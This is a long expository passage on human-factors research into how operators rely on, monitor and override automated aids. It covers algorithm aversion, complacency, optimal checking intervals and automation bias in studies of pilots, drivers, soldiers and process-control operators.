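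High stakes may make operators either less or more willing to use an aid. In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, high stakes make people try harder, and people who are trying hard do the task themselves. They suggested that misuse might not exist at all among soldiers in combat, and cited interviews in which Gulf War veterans described turning their automated systems off. We can't tell from the interviews whether that was a mistake, because we don't know how well the systems worked. In the same report, they also predicted that bigger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in the laboratory. The two predictions could both be right if high stakes encourage effort in some people and careful comparison in others, but the framework does not specify when to expect each. Schwark's study favours the first prediction, because people relied more on themselves when tasks labelled as difficult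 carried higher rewards.

Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that automation use is hard to predict because such factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

### Choosing oneself over a better aid

The clearest cases of people rejecting a superior aid come from the Army Research Laboratory's soldier-detection studies. In the version described earlier, students saw the computer's answer before giving their own, and they erred more often when the computer was wrong (0.27) than when it was right (0.13).

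In other experiments with the same kind of slides, Dzindolet and colleagues reversed the order, so each student judged a slide and rated their confidence before seeing the computer's answer. After 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the computer had made. The experimenters then offered to pick ten slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. The student had to choose whether their own answers or the computer's would count.

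Most students chose to rely on their own decisions rather than the computer's, including 81 percent of those who had just learned that the computer was far better than they were. In a related study by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the contrast to automation bias, the use of an aid's output as a shortcut that replaces one's own search. On this account, students who saw the aid's verdict first relied on it too heavily, while those who had to decide before seeing it could not use it as a shortcut and followed their preference for their own judgement.

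This may be right, but the experiments changed much more than the order. In the first version, the researchers counted errors on individual slides, while in the second they recorded a single choice made after all the slides. Students who saw the verdict first could combine it with what they had seen on each slide, but those who chose whose answers would count had to use either their own or the aid's for all ten slides. These students also had money at stake, and some could see a final score when they chose. A fair test of timing would show one group the verdict before the judgement and the other group after it, then ask both to make the same choice.

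The two error rates have a separate weakness. Students did worse when the computer was wrong, but the rates don't show how much of the difference its bad advice caused. If students working alone would have been wrong 27 percent of the time, then good advice helped and bad advice did no harm. If they would have been wrong 13 percent of the time, then bad advice caused the whole difference. The computer may also have failed on the best-camouflaged soldiers, whom students would have missed anyway.

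The contrast might also come from the type of decision. The computer was already on for students who saw its verdict first, so they only had to decide what to do with its answer. Students who chose whose answers would count were deciding whether to use the computer, with no opportunity to check it. People might therefore rely on an aid's answer once they have seen it, yet still refuse to let the aid do the task for them. Neither experiment rules this out, because the order of events and the type of decision changed together.

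The explanations given by the 81 percent suggest a mix of appraisal errors and action errors. In one of the experiments, 23 percent of participants said they didn't trust the aid as much as themselves, which looks like an appraisal error because they had seen the scores. Others felt that they ought to earn their own reward, and one wrote that it seemed more "fair" to be paid for their own performance. This sense of obligation was more common among students whose helper was another person (24 of 55) than among those whose helper was a machine (9 of 54).

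The stakes were also tiny. Suppose a student was wrong on 20 percent of slides and the computer on 10 percent. Over ten slides, the computer would earn an average of $4.50 in coupons and the student $4.00, so choosing oneself would cost 50 cents. A student might willingly pay that because relying on their own judgment was more interesting. The choice is an error only if the student cared about nothing but coupons. It doesn't follow that a doctor would give up the same margin of accuracy with a patient's health at stake.

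### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists outside the study of cockpits and control rooms later described the same problem under new names. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. They asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

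Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people changed their estimates more in response to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because they involve different comparisons. A person can prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both. Dzindolet and colleagues' students, for example, expected the machine to make less than a third as many errors as a human helper, but in the later experiments with coupons, most students chose to rely on their own judgement. Experience of the aid also matters, because people who have only heard about an algorithm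 can imagine that it is nearly perfect, while those who have used it have usually seen it fail.

Stated preferences can also differ from behaviour. Lee and See cite later work by Dzindolet's group in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated ones. Surveys of whether people trust AI advice could easily miss this difference.

### Sticking with a choice or changing it

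A decision to leave an aid off can reinforce itself. Lee and See distinguish between aids that people can observe without relying on them, such as one that highlights possible targets on a screen, and aids that must be running before anyone can see how well they work. An automatic pump controller is the second kind. An operator who switches it off after a fault no longer sees it working properly, so trust has little chance to recover even if an engineer has fixed the fault. This may explain why trust in the pasteurization plant's automation did not fully recover when the automation improved.

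Small initial differences in trust can grow. Suppose two operators start out almost equally trusting. One tries the automation, finds that it mostly works and trusts it more, while the other works by hand and learns nothing about it. After a month they may seem to have opposite temperaments. The order of good and bad experiences matters too. In one study that Lee and See describe, people trusted and used an aid less when it started out unreliable and then improved, while trust held up better when an aid started well and then declined.

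In Patton's warehouse experiment, people who first did the task by hand later chose to use the alert more often than those who first did it with the alert on. Patton had expected the opposite, because people who started with the alert would get used to it. Perhaps those who started by hand had felt the full effort of working without it. The result also conflicts with what earlier studies had suggested, since people who start manually tend to gain more confidence in themselves, which should make them less inclined to use an aid. The difference was only just significant ($p = 0.04$), so the finding needs repeating.

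Switching also takes thought, which people try to limit. Patton cites a study in which people could choose how much of a task to automate and tended to stay at one level. In another, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners. The study had only ten participants, but practice plausibly makes it easier to change one's mind. But people who change levels more often usually perform worse, so staying at one level isn't always a mistake.

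Outside the laboratory, drivers often change their minds about using automation. Nordhoff's interviewees switched their cars' automation off when they expected it to fail, when it braked for no reason or jerked the wheel, and in bad weather or heavy traffic. Some did so because a passenger was uncomfortable, because they worried about annoying other drivers, or because they enjoyed driving. Some reasons had little to do with how well the car was driving at that moment. After a software update, for instance, people might try the system briefly to find its limits.

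Nordhoff recruited mainly through Tesla forums and other online communities, and 91 percent of the interviewees were men, so the sample leans heavily toward enthusiasts. The interviews also can't show how often each reason led a driver to take over. But they do show drivers deciding repeatedly whether to use the automation, whereas the soldier-detection studies offered only a single choice. These drivers had decided to use it in general and decided again at each awkward junction, often based on what they had noticed while watching it. A driver who takes over before a difficult left turn and hands control back afterwards may be using the system better than one who never takes over.

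## How operators monitor an aid, and how much monitoring is enough

The drivers in Nordhoff's study took over when they saw the car do something they disliked, so they had to be watching it. People can look closely at only one thing at a time, so a pilot studying a chart is not watching the engine gauges. Operators therefore monitor an aid by glancing at it every so often between other tasks, which researchers call sampling.

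A conscientious operator can miss a fault because they sample a gauge rather than watch it continuously. Suppose a gauge shows each fault for 20 seconds and then resets. An operator who is also steering an aircraft and looks at the gauge once a minute will catch about one fault in three. Looking every 20 seconds would catch them all, but it would take three times as many glances away from the steering.

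### Three tasks at once

Most later research on monitoring starts from an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to stay on a target, managed the fuel, and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automated routine also monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

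For some participants, the aid's reliability stayed constant at either about 88 percent or slightly more than half. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 82 percent of the aid's failures when its reliability alternated, compared with only 33 percent when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes of using the aid.

When people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught nearly every failure, whether or not the aid's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them when they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel.

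Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and presented it as the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. The large difference was between constant and changing reliability, not between a good aid and a poor one. The changing aid spent equal time at each reliability level, so on average it was no worse than the two constant aids taken together. The number of failures therefore can't explain why the people using it caught so many more of them. A likelier explanation is that people with a constant aid settled into a routine, while each ten-minute period of low reliability gave the others a new reason to check.

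The aids in this experiment were also far less reliable than most real ones. An autopilot that missed one problem in eight would not stay in service. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Most people caught the failure when the gauges were their only task, or when they watched the gauges without automation. With the automation on and other tasks to do, only about half caught it. Fewer caught it late in the session than early.

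Exposing each participant to only one failure of the aid is realistic, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per person. Someone who checked the gauges every half minute and missed the failure by bad luck gets the same score as someone who had stopped checking.

### An experiment that found almost no effect

Four years before the three-task experiment, Thackray and Touchstone, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path and notice when three Xs replaced an altitude reading, which meant that an aircraft's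 equipment had failed.

Half the students had an aid that announced pairs at the same altitude. It missed two of the 24 pairs in a session, one in the first half hour and one near the end, so it was about 92 percent reliable. The researchers expected students with the aid to stop searching and to do worse on the two pairs it missed than students without it.

The aided students found 35 of the 40 pairs that their aid missed (two pairs for each of 20 students), and the unaided students found 36 of the same 40. The aid clearly affected only speed, and only on the first pair it missed. Aided students took an average of 28 seconds to find that pair, while unaided students took 14. By the end of the session, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

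The experiment had too few observations to rule out a moderate effect. If the 40 pairs in each group are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from 11 percentage points in the aid's favor to 16 points against it. Even the upper end is far short of the 49-point gap of 1993.

The measure was also easy to do well on. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who compared all the altitudes just once a minute could in principle have found every one. The time taken is a more sensitive measure of how often students were looking, and the aided students took longer to find the first pair the aid missed. Their times on that pair also varied much more, which suggests that a few of them had relaxed a great deal while most had not.

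Thackray and Touchstone thought that motivation might explain their result. They had told the aided students that backing up the automation was an important part of their task, and in their experience students took these simulations quite seriously. The layout of the task may also explain the result. Students had to keep scanning the altitude labels to spot the three Xs, and a missed pair would show up in the same labels, so checking the aid took little extra effort. In the 1993 simulation, participants had to look away from the steering each time they checked the gauges.

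They warned against concluding too much from two hours in a laboratory, and thought a definite answer might require long field studies that introduce rare failures into realistic work.

### Drivers who did not take over

In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people in a driving simulator where the car drove itself on an automated highway, sometimes in a tightly spaced line of cars. In one condition the automation failed, and only half of the drivers took over the speed control, as they needed to do to avoid coming uncomfortably close to another vehicle.

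In *Automatisch rijden*, a Dutch lecture on automated driving, De Waard divides the drivers who responded into three groups. The sample was so small that the smallest group, 5 percent of the sample, was one driver.

Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence of complacency, and the drivers' heart rates and self-reports did indicate less alertness and mental effort when the car drove itself. But the drivers also rated the ride with the failure as the riskiest. Some of those who did nothing may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to brake, or been unsure whether they were allowed to interfere. Such a driver monitored the system but failed to override it, so glancing at the road more often would not have helped.

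### Airline pilots at work

After the 1972 crash near Miami, airlines made monitoring the explicit job of one of the two pilots while the other flew. The monitoring pilot must call out altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends toward them. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed 16 active Boeing 747 pilots doing this job in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and an experimenter sat behind them. They still missed 35 of the 142 callouts, about a quarter.

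The pilots did not get worse as each flight went on, unlike the people in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on. The flights lasted only about 16 minutes on average, but Casner and Schooler point out that in the laboratory most of the decline occurs within the first 15. They argue that the pilots avoided this decline because they never stared at a display for long. In 22 percent of the experimenter's checks, the pilots were talking to air traffic control, talking to the other pilot or operating equipment.

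Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those that came due while they were doing something else. They didn't seem to time their other tasks to avoid the callouts, perhaps because many of the interruptions came from other people.

About every two minutes, the experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight, and 36 percent of the time they said they were not. During arrivals, when one assigned altitude follows another without a pause, pilots who reported stray thoughts had made 68 percent of the callouts just before the question, compared with 91 percent for those thinking about the flight. The pattern reversed during the approach, when pilots with stray thoughts had made 92 percent and the others 70 percent.

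During the approach phase, pilots had breaks while they waited for the controller's next instruction, and 32 of their 38 reports of stray thoughts came during those breaks. The researchers took this as circumstantial evidence that pilots partly control when their minds wander. The reversal is based on small numbers (12 of 13 callouts and 16 of 23). The question also came after the callout, so making a callout may have freed the pilot to think about something else.

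If pilots do choose when to let their minds wander, then much of monitoring is a decision. A pilot who does so between altitude changes is sampling sensibly. The rest is harder to call a decision, because on arrivals the pilots' minds wandered even when there was no convenient time for it.

The monitoring pilots' minds wandered about as often when their colleague flew by hand (33 percent of the time) as when the autopilot flew (37 percent), although flying by hand is far more prone to error. But when the autopilot was flying and both pilots were in effect just watching it, the pilot responsible for the controls reported stray thoughts 21 percent of the time and the monitoring pilot 41 percent. Responsibility seems to have affected the pilots' attention more than the reliability of what they were watching did. Adding people does not necessarily solve this problem. Four pilots were on board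 the airliner that crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013, and none noticed that its speed had fallen too low, though the instrument was in plain view.

A pilot can know the altitude but forget to call it out, so a missed callout does not always mean a missed fault. The 25 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often these pilots lost track of the aircraft.

### A rule for how often to check

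No operator can watch everything all the time. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people even in theory. Too little monitoring must therefore mean less than some achievable amount, which depends on the time and effort checks take and what they prevent.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of any real job. Suppose that each check costs $c$, in whatever unit measures lost time and attention. Faults arrive at random at a rate of $r$ per hour, and each one costs $L$ for every hour that it goes unnoticed. A check always reveals a fault if there is one. If the operator checks every $T$ hours, the checks cost $c/T$ per hour. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it waits $T/2$ hours for the next one and costs $LT/2$. The total cost per hour is

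$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rLT}{2}.$$

Frequent checks make the first term large, and rare checks make the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \frac{rL}{2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rL}}.$$

Engineers have worked on problems of this kind for decades. *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval* (2008), an article on factory quality control, traces reliability theory's search for the cheapest inspection interval back to a 1965 book.

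Let a check cost 1 unit, an unnoticed fault cost 200 units an hour, and a fault occur once every 100 hours, so that $r = 0.01$. The best interval is then one hour. If a better aid has a fault only once every 1,000 hours, the best interval is about 3.2 hours. The total costs per hour for several intervals are these:

| Time between checks | One fault per 100 hours | One fault per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
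| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3.2 hours | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 hours | 10.1 | 1.1 |

Operators should check a more reliable aid less often, but the number of checks should fall much more slowly than the number of faults. In this example, faults become ten times rarer and checks only about three times rarer. An operator who kept checking the more reliable aid every hour would be monitoring it too much, at nearly twice the minimum cost.

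Checking twice or half as often as is ideal raises the combined loss from checking and undetected faults by only a quarter. An operator therefore needs to know the fault rate only to within a factor of a few.

The ideal operator also takes longer to notice each fault when the aid is better. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for 30 minutes if the operator checks hourly, and for about 95 minutes if a second operator checks every 3.2 hours. An investigator who looked only at the second operator's one fault might think the operator had been careless, even though 3.2 hours was the best interval available.

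An operator can also cut back too far on checking. Suppose the operator responds to a tenfold fall in faults by checking a tenth as often, every ten hours. Each fault now lasts ten times as long, so faults do exactly as much damage per hour as they did with the poorer aid, and the operator has only saved some effort. If the operator checks even less often, the better aid leads to more damage than the worse one. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes this situation with a robotic car. A driver who has to grab the wheel every day stays alert and in practice. If the driver has to step in only one day in a hundred, watching the car feels pointless, but failing to watch it can still be fatal.

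The conclusion that operators should check less often, but not stop checking, depends on the calculation's assumption that a fault lasts until somebody notices it. If another person inspects the system at the end of an eight-hour shift, no fault can last longer than eight hours. With one fault every 10,000 hours, the formula gives an interval of ten hours between checks, which is longer than the shift. A single check halfway through would cost 1 unit and save about 0.3, so the operator should not check the aid during the shift.

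Checks also vary in how much they take away from other work. The best interval doubles when this loss is four times as large, so a busy operator should look less often than an idle one. This fits the experiments reasonably well. When the gauges were the only task in the 1993 simulation, looking at them took almost nothing away from other work, and people caught nearly everything. Thackray and Touchstone's students could check their aid while scanning the labels for Xs, and they also did well. The rule does not explain why people with a changing aid caught so many more failures than people with a constant one. To explain that, we have to add that operators don't know $r$ and must estimate it from what they see. If an aid's reliability keeps changing, each check also helps the operator find out how reliable the aid is at the moment, which makes checks more useful.

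### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures alone don't show complacency. Experimenters had been counting the failures that people missed and concluding that they had monitored too little. But even an operator who monitors perfectly will miss some failures, because each one may come and go while the operator is properly looking at something else. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked, then record that the operator looked less often than that.

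Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators, quotes the view that "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault might lie instead in poor system design. If a designer puts a gauge in a far corner of the panel, each look takes more effort, so even an ideal operator would check it less often.

Moray later called operators complacent if they look less often than the best strategy requires, skeptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look at about the right rate. The experiments before 2000 could not distinguish these cases. The 33 percent detection rate in the three-task simulation could have come from people who looked too rarely, or from people who looked about as often as they should have with an aircraft to steer. But the second explanation does not easily account for the other group, who had the same tasks and an aid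 whose reliability varied around the same average, and who caught 82 percent. Both groups could have been close to the best strategy only if the aid with varying reliability needed far more attention.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for this kind of simulation in their 2004 paper *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Surprisingly, the optimal way to divide attention in their model did not depend on the aid's reliability.

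This result can be reconciled with the square-root rule if faults in the simulation behave differently from those in the square-root calculation. This explanation is an inference, and their model may reach the result by another route. In the square-root calculation, a fault keeps doing damage until somebody finds it. Suppose instead that a fault shows on the gauge for a fixed time $w$ and then disappears, and that missing it carries a fixed penalty $M$. Each look then reveals any fault that began within the last $w$ seconds. The expected benefit of a look is $rwM$, and its cost is $c$.

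If the benefit exceeds the cost, the operator should look every $w$ seconds, since looking less often would miss some faults and looking more often would only show the same faults twice. If the benefit is smaller than the cost, the operator should not look at all. A change in reliability therefore affects how often the operator should look only if it moves $r$ past the point where $rwM = c$.

For example, suppose a fault shows for ten seconds and missing it is 100 times as bad as the effort of one look. Looking is worthwhile as long as the aid misses more than one fault every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The operator should therefore look every ten seconds whether the aid misses a fault every five minutes or every 90 seconds. If it misses fewer than one every 17 minutes, the best strategy is to ignore it. Laboratory aids have to fail often to give the experimenter something to count,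 so experiments tend to fall in the range where reliability doesn't affect the best strategy.

How quickly a fault does damage therefore matters as much as how rare it is. The square-root rule suits a slow leak in a chemical plant, where occasional checks are enough. A self-driving car that drifts out of its lane leaves the driver only a few seconds to react, so checking every few minutes would be almost useless. The driver has to watch nearly all the time or rely on the car completely.

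When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to results from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored least efficiently, which agrees with the 1993 finding. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor performance. Complacency is supposed to grow as people get used to a reliable machine, but these people seemed to be learning how to divide their attention.

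That counts against the idea that a reliable aid gradually lulls people, but it doesn't show that they looked often enough. If complacency means monitoring below a standard, someone who starts far below it and slowly improves is still complacent. A high cost doesn't show that people looked too rarely, because looking too often also raises the cost.

### The dispute over the concept

Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to measure complacency properly, but others wanted them to abandon the word. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener had asked in the title of a 1981 talk whether the term was useful for air safety. In the early 2000s, Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error in complex systems, argued that complacency was one of several popular ideas in their field with no real scientific standing.

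Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another without breaking it down into measurable parts, that no observation could prove the model wrong, and that people readily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover.

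The first charge applies to many accident reports. If investigators say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and their only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the explanation is circular. Lock, who writes about diving safety, quotes Dekker's complaint that complacency is "a huge term" that people use to "supposedly explain" everything from inattention to laziness.

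British railways provide an example of the third. Aerossurance reports that when the country's rail accident investigators examined accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, appearing in 75 percent of cases. In one near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from their work site safely with trains still running, then did it again after lunch. The team blamed complacency. But they had no automated aid to monitor, so the laboratory findings about gauges don't apply to them. A more informative explanation is that they took one safe walk as evidence that the next would be safe. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones recommends asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it, two mistakes that are both called "complacency".

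The charge that no evidence could count against complacency is the weakest of the three. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that an aid would make people worse at catching its misses, tested this, and reported that the prediction had mostly failed. A critic could reply that believers explained this away by saying the students had too little else to do, but the 1993 experiment tested that explanation by giving people the gauges alone and then with two other tasks, and the results could have contradicted it.

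Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the three critics in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these states in several independent ways, through behavior, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from the performance they are meant to explain. Measured mental workload, for instance, can rise while performance stays the same. Complacency was not one of the three concepts in the reply's title, and evidence that trust is measurable does not show that operators who miss failures were monitoring too little.

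Two years later, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey addressed complacency directly in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a definition, but identified three features that the definitions shared: an operator monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal value, and performs worse as a result. This adopts much of what Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They reported that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. They linked complacency to automation bias through the role that attention plays in both. Automation bias produces both omission and commission errors.

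In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker took up an earlier warning by the psychologist John Flach that explaining errors by a loss of situation awareness is circular. In such explanations, people miss things because they have lost situation awareness, and we know they have lost it because they missed things. Adding complacency to the explanation makes it longer but still circular.

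Eye tracking gives researchers a measure of monitoring that doesn't depend on whether the operator catches a failure. In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman tracked air traffic controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed a conflict their aid had failed to report had looked at the radar display less. Eye movements are still imperfect evidence, because people can look straight at something without taking it in, especially while they are talking or listening.

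Engineers have mostly kept using the disputed concepts. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, admit that states such as trust, vigilance and boredom are controversial and hard to define and measure, but find them useful for modelling how pilots and automation behave together. A rough model of attention may be enough for a designer who wants to predict how many failures a crew will miss, but an investigator who wants to blame a particular pilot needs much stronger evidence.

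Even a perfect record of an operator's glances would not show how often they should check the aid, because somebody has to decide how serious an unnoticed fault would be. An airline and a tired pilot may judge this differently. Under the square-root rule, an operator who thinks a fault is a quarter as serious as the employer does will check half as often as the employer wants. The employer might call that complacency, although the operator is checking as often as the rule requires given their own estimate.

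## What operators do with what they see

An operator can check an aid as often as required and still fail to correct its errors. Suppose Drzakowski's detector shows "SAFE" for a bag with a knife in it. The screener will stop the bag only if they look at the image, notice a shape that conflicts with the detector's answer, conclude that the detector is wrong, and search the bag.

| Step | How it can fail | Is this a wrong decision to monitor? |
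|---|---|---|
| Looking at the evidence | The screener accepts "SAFE" without studying the image | Yes, if the look was worth the time |
| Noticing the conflict | The screener looks at the image but does not take in the knife | Only if the screener chose to give it a quick glance |
| Judging who is right | The screener sees the shape but decides the detector knows better | No |
| Overriding the aid | The screener believes it is a knife but clears the bag anyway | No |

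Failures to notice are the hardest to classify because only some result from a decision about monitoring. That decision covers how closely to check as well as how often, so a screener who chooses only to glance at an image has made a decision, perhaps a bad one, while a screener who means to study it but gets distracted has not.

### Automation bias

Dzindolet and colleagues took the term automation bias from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined it in 1996. Mosier and Skitka defined it as relying on an aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition therefore covers both people who never look at the evidence and people who look but don't think about it.

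Mosier and Skitka suggested three reasons for the shortcut. It saves mental effort, people may regard the computer as an authority, and they may feel less responsible for a job they share with it.

The bias can lead to omission errors, in which operators miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow an aid's wrong advice. The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 involved something like a commission error. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon ahead of them, and the flight computer listed the beacons that matched. They picked the first one, which was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn toward it and soon hit a mountain.

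### What an aid's mistakes do to its users

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer monitoring a simulated flight for them with people who did the same job without one. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

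Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

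Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. But overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how good the aid had to be. The gain was 0.127 correct responses for each event the aid got right, and the loss was 0.516 for each event it got wrong. If $x$ is the share of events that the aid gets wrong, the two balance when

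$$0.127\,(1-x) = 0.516\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \approx 0.20.$$

Using the aid that was right 88 percent of the time was the right decision for these students, even though it led to errors they would not have made alone. An aid that was right less than about 80 percent of the time would have made the students perform worse overall, assuming they checked it no more carefully.

It is less clear that the errors came from a wrong decision about whether to monitor. The experimenters recorded which buttons the students pressed, so a student who followed a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge counted the same as one who looked and pressed the button anyway. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This suggests that many of them had stopped looking. But they answered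 the question after the task, when some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

### Pilots and the engine fire

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, is the best-known test with professionals. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, which show flight information on computer screens instead of separate dials. Their simulated flights included opportunities for both kinds of error, among them a false engine-fire alert. Pilots acted on the alert even though the other engine indications did not support it.

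When the pilots later described their decisions, they were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who never checked the other instruments might therefore sincerely report that those instruments had confirmed the fire. Interviews after an accident could have the same problem and make a failure to check seem like a failure of judgement.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

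An engine fire is also a special case. Ignoring a real one could be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine, so a pilot who doubts the alert might still have good reason to act on it.

Skitka tested this possibility in three studies, in which 200 students read scenarios. In one scenario, a flight computer reported that an aircraft's first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to turn off. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer.

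In the other two scenarios, an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, only one source recommended action. Students leaned toward action whichever source recommended it. In the reactor scenario, they chose to shut the plant down in a little over two-thirds of cases, both when the computer recommended it and when the gauges indicated it. Some commission errors may therefore come from a preference for acting in a possible emergency, since aids usually recommend action.

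The scenarios show that people can judge a conflict between sources sensibly when they know that it exists and how reliable each source is. They can't establish Skitka's conclusion that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, rather than because they check them and then discount them. The students were given both sources and told about the conflict, so they didn't have to look for the information or notice the conflict themselves. To find out where people go wrong in a live task, researchers needed a record of what people looked at.

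### Recording what people open

A research group in Berlin designed its experiments to record which information participants checked. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis, and the participant had to order a repair. To check the diagnosis, they could click on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading appeared for only ten seconds, so the computer could log which ones a participant had opened. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis.

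In two experiments published in 2008, a diagnostic aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a series of correct ones. In one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21 percent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. In the other, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 74 percent did. Of those who followed it, 80 percent had not opened all the readings they needed.

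While the aid was still working properly, the people who later followed its wrong diagnosis opened on average 49 percent of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, compared with 89 percent for those who later rejected it. This is good evidence that skipping checks leads to commission errors, because the researchers measured the checking before the error occurred.

But the other 20 percent of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. With only 23 people in the analysis, this was three or four participants, few enough that they could have been unusual cases.

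Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found many more. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three had aids that diagnosed the faults and then offered different amounts of help, from none to carrying out the whole response once the student approved it. The researchers warned students with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

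The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three aids. In the group working by hand, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 7 had checked its diagnosis incompletely and 11 had opened everything they needed to check it.

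These students also checked more thoroughly in general, opening about 93 percent of the necessary readings while the aid was working. When most people check the readings, most of the remaining errors must come from later steps. If the 7 students who checked incompletely had opened all the necessary readings and made the right diagnosis, there would still have been 11 errors out of 18.

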